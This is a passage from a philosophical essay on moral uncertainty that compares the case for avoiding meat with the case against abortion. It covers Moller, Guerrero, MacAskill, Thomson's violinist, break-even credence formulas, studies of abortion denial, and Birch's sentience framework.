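This establishes some risk, though perhaps less than it first appears. Each objection would defeat the Deprivation Argument on its own, so the argument succeeds only if every objection fails. Suppose someone considers the objections from personal identity and from duties to aid, and is 80 per cent sure of each. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Other objections would lower this figure, and other arguments against abortion would raise the total risk. But even a 4 per cent chance of doing something about as bad as killing an innocent person is hard to dismiss.

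### Frank and Sally

A person could admit this risk and still think it has no bearing on what to do. Moller quotes the philosopher Simon May, who calls this kind of doubt "normatively inert" in politics. May thinks the mere possibility that a policy is wrong gives a political agent no reason to change it unless something shows that it actually is wrong. Moller tries to refute the general form of this view with two examples.

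Moller imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, who has to choose between two plans for a research project. Both would get the work done, but plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that plan B is permissible. Six think plan A is permissible too, but four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank trusts the committee and has no time to look into the question himself. He chooses plan A to avoid the extra paperwork. Moller thinks Frank has done something objectionable, even though plan A is more likely than not to be permissible.

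Sally has a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to have a severe disability, though the child's life would still be worth living. If she waits a month, she can conceive a healthy child. She reasons that conceiving now would harm nobody, because a child conceived next month would come from a different egg and sperm and so be a different child. She thinks this reasoning is slightly more likely than not to be correct. But she knows that most people who disagree think conceiving now would be deeply wrong. She conceives now anyway because waiting would be a little less convenient.

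Moller asks readers to judge Sally by her own beliefs rather than criticise her simply because they think her reasoning is mistaken. He thinks she went wrong by those beliefs, because she took a substantial chance of doing something terrible for almost no benefit. He also argues from regret, using the example of someone who cares only about pleasure and has an affair, then years later comes to value loyalty and wishes they hadn't. If we can foresee changes of mind like this, Moller argues, we already have a reason to take seriously the possibility that our present values are mistaken.

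Philosophical Disquisitions' *How should we respond to moral risk?* (2013) finds it ironic that Moller defends caution with thought experiments after arguing that thought experiments easily mislead us. But seeing that Frank was careless takes less subtlety than working out what we owe a violinist, so the objection isn't fatal. Another weakness is that Frank doesn't know what the four objectors saw in plan A, so he may be missing facts, like Jill outside the abandoned house, as well as moral insight. Moller admits that the case is unusual in this way and offers Sally's to compensate. The argument for taking purely moral doubt seriously therefore rests mostly on Sally's case, and many readers will find it hard to set aside their own view of what she did.

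Frank and Sally also have almost nothing to lose by being careful. In that respect they are closer to Douglas choosing his dinner than to a woman deciding whether to continue a pregnancy. The examples support the claim that moral risk sometimes matters, but they do not show how much anyone must give up to avoid it.

### Five factors

Moller argues that people have a reason to avoid moral risk, but he does not think they must always avoid it. If they had to, a person might have to ruin their life to avoid a remote chance of a trivial wrong, and nothing would be permissible when both acting and refraining might be wrong. The strength of the reason varies, and he lists five factors that affect it, without claiming that the list is complete.

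The obvious factors are how likely the act is to be wrong and how wrong it would be. A person should weigh these against the burden of refraining. Moller departs most clearly from the Vatican in allowing this comparison, since the Vatican treats a fetus's life as too fundamental to weigh against even very serious disadvantages.

A person who brought the choice on themselves may also have to accept greater burdens to avoid a possible wrong than someone whom a third party forced into it. By that standard, a woman pregnant after rape could justify refusing burdens that another woman might have to accept. Moller also argues that if abortion is harder to justify than men thought, they have more reason to avoid causing an unintended pregnancy and should accept greater burdens to avoid it, which might include a vasectomy.

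The remaining factor is whether refraining is also morally risky, as it is on many controversial questions. Euthanasia may be wrong, but so may letting an infant suffer horribly when it will soon die anyway. Arguments from risk have little force in such cases. Meat is different, because eating it may contribute to massive unjustified suffering and no moral view seems to forbid abstaining from it. Moller thinks abortion is usually like meat in this way, since if women were generally obliged to have abortions, it would generally be wrong to give birth. He allows for exceptions, such as a child whose life would not be worth living, or a community where another birth would mean that others starve.

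Moller agrees that a pregnancy can ruin a young woman's life, but he counts this as a harm to her, which may permit her to have an abortion without obliging her to have one. A parent who ruins his own life to give his child a small pleasure "might be crazy but he's not immoral."

He concludes that most women considering an abortion have a moral reason against it, "probably not a weak one", which other considerations can override. Its strength depends on the woman's circumstances, and he doesn't try to say how the factors add up in a particular case. He doubts that the argument carries over to a legislator, who would be imposing the costs on other people.

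Moller presented versions of the paper from 2003 onwards. In a footnote, he says he was amazed at how consistently audiences were more receptive when his main example was vegetarianism, and how hostile they became when it was abortion. He suggests that the arguments may really differ, or that philosophy departments may lack political diversity. His evidence is anecdotal. He gives no numbers, and he could not compare the same audience's response to both versions.

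### Accept both, reject both, or find a difference

Matheson also applies the principle he uses against meat to abortion. Experts are divided over abortion too, and hardly anyone thinks that continuing an ordinary pregnancy is wrong. Under his principle, many abortions are therefore wrong, whatever the fetus's actual status. Matheson makes an exception when the woman's life is in danger or the fetus is seriously impaired, because it is controversial whether continuing the pregnancy is permissible in those cases. He thinks the principle forbids eating meat in almost every situation his readers will face, but he claims only that it forbids many abortions.

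Matheson's argument has the advantage of not requiring a theory of personhood. But he thinks expert opinion may soon shift towards the view that abortion is permissible, in which case the objection to it would no longer apply. The principle is also demanding in other ways. It implies that most people do wrong by not giving more to charity, because experts disagree about whether failing to give more is seriously wrong, and almost nobody thinks giving more would be. Matheson's weaker principle exempts people who would have to make a significant moral sacrifice, and he thinks it plausible that growing another organism in one's body is such a sacrifice. He concludes that the verdict on abortion depends on which version of the principle is correct.

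Other philosophers treat the result about abortion as evidence against the principle. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Weatherson says that Lockhart's rule is "not just for left-wingers", since it counts against abortion as well as eating steak. He adds that the consequences are so striking that one might fear a quick refutation by *modus tollens*, which rejects a principle because its consequence is false. But he gives this little weight, and his main objection is that people have no duty to be guided by their moral doubts.

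The quick refutation would work only for someone who is more confident that abortion is permissible than that the principle is true. The argument is meant for people who are unsure about abortion, and they can't easily claim to have that confidence. The refutation also would not work against Moller, who concludes only that there is a reason against abortion and accepts that it may be outweighed.

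To look for a difference between the cases, Guerrero begins with a woman whose situation is as close to Douglas's as he can make it. She is ten weeks pregnant and, after much thought, cannot decide whether the fetus has the same moral status as an infant. She would give the child up for adoption, has no worries about her health, and finds pregnancy only mildly inconvenient. The father will support whatever she decides. She has an abortion because she would rather not be pregnant for another six months. Guerrero thinks she is plausibly blameworthy under Don't Know, Don't Kill, and he accepts that result.

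The woman's case differs slightly from Douglas's. Douglas wonders only whether a pig has enough moral status to make killing it for food wrong, while the woman wonders whether the fetus has the same moral status as an infant. Another woman could be sure that it does not, but unsure whether it has a lesser but still significant moral status. The principle would apply to her as well, so it covers more women than the example suggests.

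Guerrero's main point is that few women are in this position. Many have no doubt about the fetus's status, so the principle does not apply to them. Others reasonably believe that something morally substantial compels them to end the pregnancy. His examples include the effect of a child on a woman's plans and happiness, the financial and emotional difficulty of raising it, the experience and health risks of pregnancy, and social stigma or punishment. He concludes that the principle condemns only "a clear minority" of the abortions women consider.

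Guerrero recognises that a calculation might not support him. If a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the fetus has the status of a person, and killing a person is an enormous wrong, then most of these reasons would not outweigh the expected harm. Guerrero says that cases like this are part of why he prefers the everyday sense of "compels" to the mathematical one. MacAskill quotes that remark beside Weatherson's about *modus tollens*, and Guerrero does also let a view about abortion count against a principle.

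The everyday sense has its own problem, because it requires a person to believe that she has decisive moral reason to act, not just that she may. Guerrero says he finds it hard to think of a case in which someone is permitted to kill an organism of unknown status but not required to. Moller's account of the burdens of pregnancy provides such a case, because it holds that they permit a woman to have an abortion but do not require her to. A woman who sees her own situation this way, and who is unsure about the fetus's moral status, does not believe that anything compels her to have an abortion. On a strict reading of Don't Know, Don't Kill, she would be blameworthy for having one, as Douglas is for his act, however heavy the burden she wants to avoid.

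## The reply that more is at stake in pregnancy than in a meal

Most people think the size of the burden should matter. Douglas loses a little pleasure by eating something else, while a woman who continues an unwanted pregnancy can lose her health, her schooling or her income. Someone who accepts the argument about meat can therefore replace step 1 of the symmetry charge with a caution principle that weighs the burden against the risk.

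MacAskill uses three cases to show how alike the choices look. Julia is deciding whether to speed round a blind corner on her way to work. She thinks it unlikely that anyone is crossing the road, but if someone is, speeding will severely injure them. Harry is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish. He thinks it unlikely that animals matter morally, but if they do, eating meat is a grave wrong. Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and is deciding whether to have an abortion or to have the child and give it up for adoption. She thinks it unlikely that a fetus at that stage has a right to life, but if it does, an abortion is a grave wrong.

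| Option | If the unlikely possibility is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Julia speeds | She severely injures someone | She gets to work sooner |
| Julia slows down | She arrives slightly later | She arrives slightly later |
| Harry eats meat | He commits a grave wrong | He enjoys his dinner more |
| Harry eats the vegetarian dish | He enjoys his dinner less | He enjoys his dinner less |
| Isobel has an abortion | She commits a grave wrong | She avoids the costs of pregnancy |
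| Isobel has the child | She bears considerable costs | She bears considerable costs |

Julia should obviously slow down, even though an accident is unlikely. If Harry's choice is like hers, he should order the vegetarian dish, and if Isobel's choice is like Harry's, she should have the child. But Isobel would have to go through pregnancy, childbirth and separation from her child, while Julia would only be a little late. MacAskill had avoided this difficulty in the earlier Uehiro Centre post by discussing only abortions "for reasons of convenience".

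### The break-even credence

Let *p* be a person's credence that a being has moral status, *W* the size of the wrong of killing it if it does, and *C* the cost of abstaining. One can then compare the options by their expected choiceworthiness, which is how strongly each moral view favours an option, multiplied by one's credence in that view and summed over all the views. Going ahead scores

*p* × (−*W*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −*pW*

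and abstaining scores −*C*, because the cost is the same whether or not the being has moral status. Abstaining is better when *pW* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*W*.

The break-even credence, which was *b*/100 in Douglas's case, is therefore *C*/*W* in general. It rises as abstaining becomes more burdensome and falls as the possible wrong becomes more serious.

Some invented numbers show how this could separate the two cases. Suppose that giving up meat at one meal is a burden of 1 point and that killing the animal, if it has moral status, is a wrong of 1,000 points. The break-even credence is then 1/1,000, or 0.1 per cent. If continuing a pregnancy is a burden of 2,000 points and killing a fetus with full moral status is a wrong of 10,000 points, the break-even credence is 2,000/10,000, or 20 per cent. On these numbers, someone who is 10 per cent confident that the animal has moral status, and equally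 confident that the fetus has full moral status, should skip the meat but need not continue the pregnancy.

The formula also answers an objection in the comments on the Uehiro Centre post. A reader named Simon points out that nobody driving at 20 mph on a straight road can rule out killing someone, yet parents may still drive their children to school. The chance of a death on such a trip is below the formula's break-even point, while the chance at Julia's blind corner is above it.

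A threshold as low as 0.1 per cent also raises the worry that the argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Several readers made this comparison. Another commenter, Nick, replied that people sensibly insure themselves against risks of under 1 per cent, and that the comparison would be fair only if the odds were around one in a thousand. The invented numbers for the meal give exactly that threshold. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that pigs matter is far above it, so the worry doesn't apply to them, but someone barely over 0.1 per cent might reasonably distrust the calculation.

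### What an unwanted pregnancy costs

To estimate *C*, researchers need to compare women who continue an unwanted pregnancy with similar women who end one. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, so the best studies use situations in which who gets an abortion is nearly random.

From 2006, abortion was legal in Colombia on several grounds, including a risk to the woman's health, but hospitals and insurers often refused to provide it. A woman could then petition a judge to protect her constitutional rights. The courts assigned these petitions at random, so chance determined whether her judge was male or female. Londoño-Vélez and Saravia (2025), in *The Impact of Being Denied a Wanted Abortion*, studied the petitions filed in Medellín between 2006 and 2022. Male judges rejected 62 per cent of the petitions they heard, and female judges were 20 percentage points less likely to reject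 one.

The study observed the women an average of six years later, and some up to 15 years later. A refusal lowered their labour force participation by 15 percentage points and their chance of finishing high school by 10 points. It made them 19 points more likely to live in poverty and 27 points more likely to be single mothers.

A refusal also raised a woman's risk of dying within nine months by 2.5 percentage points, but this figure does not belong in *C*. The additional deaths were from infections among women who did not give birth, which suggests unsafe abortions. A woman who decides to continue her pregnancy avoids that risk but faces others. *Who receives abortions at 6- or 16-weeks' gestation?*, a case study from Ohio, cites research associating childbirth with a risk of death at least 14 times that of abortion. That ratio does not show how large either risk is. *If abortion substantially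 risks homicide, it should be illegal* argues that where health care is good, only a small percentage of women seeking abortions face severe health risks.

The psychological evidence is harder to interpret. *The Consequences of Abortion Denial on Women's Physical and Mental Health* (Londoño-Vélez and Saravia, 2026) used 108,126 petitions from four Colombian cities to compare women whose judges were strict or lenient in other cases. A refusal raised a woman's chance of receiving a mental-health diagnosis by 26 percentage points in the three months after she filed, but by only half a percentage point about three years later. Distress may not explain all of the early increase, because a threat to mental health was a legal ground for abortion and a woman who had lost her case therefore had a reason to seek a diagnosis. Emergency visits and hospital stays also increased, and the harm to health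 was greater later in pregnancy, which matters for someone in Isobel's position.

In the United States, the Turnaway Study followed nearly 1,000 women who sought abortions at 30 facilities. Some were just under the facility's gestational limit, while others had just passed it and were turned away. In a commentary, *The Turnaway Study*, the study's researchers argue that the groups were alike beforehand, as three years of earlier credit reports suggested, so later differences were due to the abortion or its refusal. Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic Consequences of Being Denied an Abortion*, compared ten years of credit reports and found that being refused an abortion caused a large rise in financial distress that lasted several years.

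However, the Turnaway Study found no lasting difference in mental health. *Perceived stress and emotional social support* reports that the women the clinics turned away were the most stressed at first, but that this difference was temporary. *If abortion substantially risks homicide, it should be illegal* makes the stronger claim that continuing an unwanted pregnancy carries little or no more risk to mental health than an abortion. The Colombian results count against that claim for the first months, but they also suggest that most of the difference is gone after three years.

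A study in Nepal also followed women for five years. *The impact of abortion denial on women's empowerment in Nepal (2019–2024)* found that those who could not get an abortion were less likely to be in school and had less say in household decisions. Unlike in Colombia, no lottery decided who got an abortion, so other differences between the women may explain part of the result.

All these studies measure the effects of being refused an abortion, which differ from the effects of choosing to continue a pregnancy. Much of the lost income and schooling probably comes from raising a child, and Isobel plans on adoption. A woman who continues by choice may also cope better than one who is refused an abortion. But many women end their pregnancies in some other way after a refusal. In the larger Colombian study, refusals prevented about 50 recorded abortions for every 100 women but led to only about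 21 more births. The average effect of a refusal may therefore understate the effect of having a child. The evidence shows that *C* is often large and varies greatly between women, but it does not provide a number for the formula.

### How bad the killing would be

The 20 per cent threshold depends as much on *W* as on *C*. With the invented numbers, killing a fetus with full moral status is only five times as bad as the burden of pregnancy. Few people would accept that ratio if the victim were an adult. It would be wrong for someone to avoid nine months of serious illness by taking a 19 per cent chance of killing a stranger.

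Suppose instead that the killing is 1,000 times as bad as the burden. *W* is then 2,000,000, and the break-even credence for abortion falls to 0.1 per cent, the same as for the meal in the original example, because the higher *W* cancels the higher *C*. One could also raise *W* for the pig, since the Uehiro Centre post puts both possible wrongs in the same range as murder. The threshold for abortion would then still be 2,000 times the threshold for the meal, but this would make no practical difference to someone with a credence of 10 per cent in each wrong, who would be far above both thresholds.

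It is also unclear whether a person's own burdens can be weighed against killing in this way. Moller counts the burdens of pregnancy as permitting an abortion without requiring one, whereas the formula implies that a woman whose credence is below the break-even level has more reason to have the abortion than to continue the pregnancy. However, the reply only has to show that she may have the abortion.

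But people usually may not kill to spare themselves a burden. A parent may not kill his child to save himself from ruin. If the fetus has the same moral status as that child, the size of the burden alone does not explain why abortion is different. The explanation has to involve the nature of the burden, which is that the fetus lives by using the woman's body.

### The violinist

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave an explanation of this kind in 1971. She grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person from conception, and asks the reader to imagine waking up in a hospital bed connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease. Only the reader has the right blood type to save him, so a society of music lovers has kidnapped the reader and plugged the violinist's circulatory system into the reader's kidneys. He will recover in nine months but will die if the reader unplugs him before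 then.

Thomson thinks staying connected would be very kind but not obligatory. The violinist is certainly a person with a right to life, but she argues that this right does not include a right to use someone else's kidneys. In the same way, a fetus could have full moral status and still have no claim to the use of the woman's body. If Thomson is right, being certain that a fetus has the same moral status as a child would not settle whether abortion is wrong.

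One can add this to the formula with a second credence, *q*, that abortion is wrong given that the fetus has full moral status. The expected wrong is then *pqW*, and caution wins only when

*p* > *C*/(*qW*).

With the original numbers and *q* = 0.5, the threshold doubles to 2,000/(0.5 × 10,000), or 40 per cent. At *q* = 0.2 it reaches 100 per cent, so even someone certain of the fetus's status would have no overall reason to continue the pregnancy.

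With *W* at 2,000,000, the same argument has much less effect. A *q* of 0.5 raises the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and *q* would have to fall to 0.005 to bring it back to 20 per cent. That would mean being 99.5 per cent sure that Thomson's conclusion holds for the pregnancy in question. Moller doubts the violinist argument because of cases in which people must make great sacrifices to help a stranger, and these doubts make such confidence hard to justify.

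Thomson's example may also affect *W*. Even if refusing to stay connected to the violinist is wrong, many people would think it less bad than murder, since it withdraws help that only one person can give. Someone who sees pregnancy this way could reasonably use a figure closer to 10,000 than to 2,000,000, even for a fetus with full moral status. Others will say that most abortions kill the fetus rather than merely stop supporting it, and will keep the higher figure. The reply is therefore strongest for people who think of abortion as a refusal to help.

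The kidnapping in the example makes it closest to pregnancy after rape. Critics object that in other cases the woman took part in the act that made the fetus dependent on her. Thomson answers with another story in which people-seeds drift through the air like pollen and take root in carpets. A householder fits the best mesh screens she can buy, but one screen is defective and a seed gets in. Thomson thinks the person-plant has no right to the house, even though the householder could have lived with bare floors or sealed windows. By analogy, a woman whose contraception fails has not given the fetus a right to her body.

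The story helps less when the woman used no contraception. Some defenders of abortion point out that even she has not made the fetus worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed, whereas a driver who injures a pedestrian makes a healthy person need help. An opponent can reply that parents owe their children care even though the children would not have existed without them. A person who finds this reply convincing should use a higher *q* for pregnancies that follow a known risk and a lower one for pregnancies that result from rape.

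Thomson does not defend every abortion. She says it would be indecent for a woman in her seventh month to have one just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. Her argument therefore depends partly on how heavy the burden is, and *q* should be higher when the burden is slight.

### Guerrero's woman and real women

Guerrero reaches a similar result without numbers, since under his principle the woman who is ten weeks pregnant is at fault only because she has no substantial reason for an abortion. He admits that some readers would call her circumstances contrived. Almost every detail of her case rules out a reason that women actually have, such as fear for their health or the prospect of raising a child without support.

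Research on why women seek abortions supports him. *Understanding why women seek abortions in the US* found that women gave a wide range of reasons and described lacking the financial, emotional or physical resources to care for a child. *The end of Roe v. Wade* reports that 76 per cent of those seeking abortions in the Turnaway Study did not have enough money to cover their living expenses, and that 51 per cent lived below the federal poverty level. These were women at particular clinics in one country, and adoption could relieve some of their worries. Still, few of them can have faced only a mild inconvenience if they continued the pregnancy.

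Guerrero adds that one should judge a woman's belief that she is compelled against the options she actually has when she decides. If she cannot afford to miss work, the fact that a fairer society would give her paid leave does not undermine her belief. This makes his exception broader than it first sounds, though her belief must still be reasonable.

Guerrero also uses the work of Thomson and Frances Kamm. If they are right that a woman may save her own life even at the expense of a fetus with full moral status, then she can reasonably believe that the need to save her life compels her to have an abortion when the fetus's status is uncertain. Other writers argue that a woman may decide what happens inside her body even when her life is not in danger. Guerrero does not endorse all these arguments. He needs only the weaker claim that a woman would not obviously be unreasonable to rely on them.

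At the end of his paper, Guerrero suggests that people are more clearly aware of their doubts about fetuses than of their doubts about animals. He therefore thinks abortion differs from eating meat mainly in how strong the reasons for it are.

### When meat costs more

The same reasoning should excuse some people who eat animal products, such as Jensen with his allergies, or people who live by hunting or herding and may have little else to eat. If a meat meal is worth 300 points to such a person, the break-even credence with *W* = 1,000 is 30 per cent, higher than the 20 per cent in the original abortion example. Guerrero even allows that, if nothing else were enjoyable, enjoying some food might matter enough morally to excuse killing an animal of uncertain status, though he doubts that this is the ordinary case.

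A lifetime without meat may be a heavy burden even for someone with no special need of it, but the possible wrongs of eating meat add up too. If going without meat at one dinner is a burden of 1 point and eating it risks a wrong of 1,000, forty years of dinners without meat come to 14,600 points, more than seven times the invented figure for a pregnancy. The ratio of burden to possible wrong is still 1 to 1,000. The break-even credence rises only if giving up meat altogether is a greater burden than the sum of the separate meals, for example because it damages a person's health or cuts them off from their family's traditions.

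### The shopper and the slaughterhouse

Another difference between abortion and buying meat counts against the reply. An abortion ends the life of a particular fetus, whereas a shopper buys meat from a pig that is already dead, and one purchase may not change how many pigs farmers raise. A person could therefore be sure that pigs have moral status and still doubt that buying pork is wrong.

One answer is that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a certain small one. Suppose a shop orders one fewer crate of 100 chickens each time its sales fall by 100. A shopper who gives up one chicken has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the smaller order, and so spares one chicken on average. Waste and surplus stock may weaken this link. If giving up a chicken spares only a tenth of a chicken on average, *W* for the meal falls from 1,000 to 100 and the threshold rises to 1 per cent, which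 is still well below the credence of someone with serious doubts about killing animals.

Another answer is that a shopper can share in the wrong without making a difference. MacAskill cites Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for what they do together, whatever difference each makes. By this principle, if shoppers and farmers together wrong the animals, each shopper is accountable. Guerrero similarly suggests that a driver who is sure her own trips will not ruin the climate may still have reason not to take part in a practice that would ruin it if everyone took part.

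Someone unsure about complicity can treat it like Thomson's argument and multiply *W* by their credence that buying meat is wrong if the animals matter. A credence of 0.5 raises the threshold for the meal from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The shopper's distance from the killing therefore weakens the case against meat, but giving up the meal is so small a sacrifice that only near certainty that buying meat is harmless and blameless would remove that case.

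## The reply that animals are sentient and early fetuses are not

A heavy burden on the woman does not make the fetus any less likely to matter morally, so comparing burdens does not refute step 3 of the symmetry charge. Another reply disputes that step by holding that we owe caution only to beings that might be sentient. Pigs and chickens very probably are sentient, while a fetus in the first weeks of pregnancy, when most abortions take place, very probably is not. On this view, someone could give up pork because pigs might matter morally and have no similar reason to avoid an early abortion.

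How well this reply works depends on how much evidence of sentience is needed to justify caution. Early fetuses would qualify if a bare possibility were enough, but so would bacteria and trees. Requiring proof would exclude fish and crabs, and perhaps chickens too.

### Birch's framework

Lawmakers had often been told to give animals the benefit of the doubt, but seldom what that meant in practice. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a deliberately low standard of evidence for them to use. He explained in a reply to his critics, *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), that one statistically significant experiment showing one credible sign of sentience should be enough to call for action on a whole order of animals, such as the decapods, which include crabs and lobsters. Lawmakers should then, in his view, either protect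 the order or urgently fund more research on it.

Some critics wanted at least two signs of sentience. Birch answered that one sign is harder to find than it sounds, because having nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage, is not enough. The animal has to combine what they detect with other information, for instance by trading off a harmful stimulus against something it wants. Experiments had found decapods doing this. Another critic wanted lawmakers to presume that every animal, including sponges, is sentient until someone showed otherwise. Birch answered that it is unclear what evidence of non-sentience would look like.

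Birch's current version, from 2024, covers humans as well as animals and uses the term "sentience candidate". A being is a candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to work out what might harm the being and how to prevent it. To judge what is realistic, Birch ranks theories of consciousness by how much brain they require. On the strictest theories he takes seriously, sentience requires a part of the prefrontal cortex that is greatly expanded in primates. On the most generous, it requires only the midbrain, or something that does the same job in another kind of brain. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he gives no single theory more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. He thinks policymakers should take all the theories in this range seriously and set aside speculation beyond it. The idea that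 a spinal cord is enough for sentience falls outside the range, and doctors already assume it is false when they remove organs from brain-dead donors whose spinal cords may still work.

Birch starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. He infers that it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. A precaution is proportionate if it does enough, given how bad the suffering might be, how good the evidence is and how strong the reasons for the activity are. A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything should still look at the evidence and consider stunning them before boiling. But being a candidate doesn't guarantee any particular protection. If dust mites were candidates, we might reasonably conclude that nothing we could do for them was proportionate. Birch would have panels of citizens,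 informed by experts, make these judgements, because "err on the side of caution" could otherwise mean anything from a token gesture to a new way of life.

*Sentience and society*, a commentary, argues that the framework makes too little allowance for the values that scientists bring to the evidence. Birch had described a similar problem in the debate over crabs. A European panel overstated the case for their sentience in 2005, and the British bioscience sector misleadingly replied that extensive studies had found no evidence of it. Research on fetal sentience is at least as vulnerable to this problem, since people on every side of the abortion debate have a stake in the result.

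### Pigs, chickens, fish and crabs

Birch also helped draft *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024). Its signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. Scientific American reported that they also consider it irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions about an animal. Consciousness is slightly broader than sentience, because it includes experiences that feel neither good nor bad.

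The Declaration eventually had 480 signatures, but the number is poor evidence of how far scientists agree, because it doesn't show how many disagreed. Andrews explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that she, Birch and Jeff Sebo worked out the text with 39 scholars and then invited experts who agreed with it to sign. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, published an objection that called the Declaration a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research. Some specialists also argue that fish don't feel pain because they have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain.

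In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025), Birch writes that the idea that all vertebrates and many invertebrates are conscious is less controversial among scientists than it once was. The remaining disagreement is mostly about fish and invertebrates. Someone deciding whether to eat pork or chicken can be fairly confident that the animal was sentient.

### When a fetus might feel pain

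In 2010, a working group of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), a British professional body, concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks because its cortex does not yet have the necessary connections. The group drafted an answer, beginning with "No", for doctors whose patients asked whether the fetus would feel pain. In 2022, a second RCOG group wrote more cautiously that pain before 28 weeks was unlikely. It saw no basis for giving a fetus pain relief before an abortion in the first or second trimester.

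Stuart Derbyshire, an expert on fetal pain, served on both groups. In the 1990s he denied that fetuses could feel pain at any stage, but in 2020 he and John Bockmann argued that pain may not require the cortex. Even if it does, they added, connections to the subplate, a layer that develops before the cortex, may serve the same function from about 12 weeks. Birch complains that the 2022 report did not cite this article, although Derbyshire was in the group.

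The evidence about the subplate is thin, and some of it comes from a study of hearing in ferrets. But Birch thinks midbrain theories had already made early pain a realistic possibility. In his view, the 2010 group was wrong to conclude that pain is impossible without the cortex just because most pain neuroscientists think so. Doctors have been overconfident in this way before. Until the 1980s, they performed major surgery on some infants without anaesthesia.

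Birch therefore counts human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, at about 12 weeks. That is the earliest date for which he has found credible evidence, and he would move it if the evidence changed. He does not claim that sentience begins at that point.

Opponents of abortion have noticed the same disagreement. The campaign group Right To Life UK reports a speech in which Lord Moylan, a member of the House of Lords, contrasted the RCOG's advice with the NHS's recommendation of pain relief for fetuses during operations. The group also quotes the British Association of Perinatal Medicine, which points out that babies born at 22 weeks respond physically to pain and sees no reason to think fetuses of the same age differ. Moylan's contrast is weaker evidence of fetal pain than it seems, because surgeons have reason to suppress a fetus's stress response whether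 or not it feels anything. The stress could bring on early labour, and a sudden movement could ruin the operation.

Birch told 80,000 Hours that fish have versions of the midbrain mechanisms that may be enough for simple experiences, that bees have something that works similarly, and that in a human fetus these mechanisms start working before the cortex does. Someone who gives up fish because the midbrain may be enough cannot consistently require a working cortex before taking pain in an 18-week fetus seriously.

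### How many abortions come before that point

Most abortions take place before 12 weeks. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report *Abortion Surveillance* (2024), 78.6 per cent of abortions in 2022 took place at nine weeks or earlier and 92.8 per cent at 13 weeks or earlier. Four of the 52 reporting areas provided no data. These were still the CDC's latest figures in December 2026. New (2026) pointed out that month, in *CDC Continues to Delay Releasing Abortion Data*, that the agency had published no figures for any full year since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022.

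In England and Wales, 89.3 per cent of abortions in 2023 took place before ten weeks, up from 82.5 per cent in 2019, according to *Abortion statistics, England and Wales, 2023* (2026), a summary by the abortion provider BPAS. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) compiled the underlying data from clinics' notification forms. BPAS dates the shift to the introduction of early medical abortion at home in 2020. A backlog has delayed the figures for 2024 and 2025, according to the Department's *Abortion statistics in England and Wales*.

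So if caution begins at about 12 weeks, it does not apply to roughly nine abortions in ten. The woman in Guerrero's example, who was ten weeks pregnant, would have no sentience-based reason to refrain, but MacAskill's Isobel, at twenty weeks, would. Later abortions are still numerous, with about 44,000 taking place after 13 weeks if the American percentages hold for all 613,383 abortions that the CDC counted.

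### Suffering and killing

Birch does not conclude that these later abortions are wrong. He thinks the ethics of abortion depends mainly on whether the fetus is a person and on the woman's right to control her own body. He observes that most people do not think a cow or a pig has a right to life merely because it is sentient. He wants clinicians to tell patients that fetal pain is possible after 12 weeks, and he thinks pain relief may be appropriate in some cases.

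Birch's framework is about suffering, whereas Douglas's question was about killing. The framework separates meat from abortion even late in pregnancy, because a clinic can give a fetus pain relief before an abortion, while a painkiller at slaughter would not make up for an animal's weeks in a crowded shed. But it gives no reason to spare a pig that has lived well and will die painlessly. Anyone who wants to condemn that killing has to add that it is, or may be, wrong to kill a sentient being. Birch says that people who believe sentience implies a right to life should feel pressure to hold a consistent view about animals and fetuses.

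The legal scholar Gary Francione holds that every sentient being has a right to life, though other rights can sometimes override it. Yet in 1995 he argued that animal rights and abortion raise different moral problems. According to Abbate's account in *Adventures in Moral Consistency*, he argued that the state can protect an animal without invading the privacy of the person who exploits it, but can protect a fetus only by controlling what happens inside a woman's body. When a woman's rights and a fetus's rights conflict, either the woman or the legal system must decide. Francione regards the legal system as sexist, so he concludes that the woman should decide.

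Abbate replies that this may show who should have the legal power to decide, but a person with that power can still choose wrongly. Francione accepts that fetuses are probably sentient in the second and third trimesters, so on his own premises they have a right to life, and killing one needs the same kind of justification as killing a sentient animal. A woman may end a pregnancy that endangers her life or health, for example, just as we may kill a rabid dog that is about to attack a friend. For other abortions, Abbate uses Clare Palmer's idea that people owe help to animals that their voluntary actions have made dependent. Abbate infers that a woman owes similar help to a sentient fetus if it depends on her because of what she voluntarily did or failed to do.

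Exempting early fetuses from moral concern can be inconsistent, and Abbate thinks the exemption should end at eight weeks. Francione doubts that first-trimester fetuses are sentient because their cortex is undeveloped. But he calls lobsters "clearly sentient", although they have no neocortex, and he watches where he walks in case insects are sentient. Abbate argues that a fetus at eight weeks has pain receptors and a rudimentary brain and reacts to a needle, which is much the same evidence that Francione accepts for lobsters. On this view, he should give the fetus the same benefit of the doubt he gives insects.

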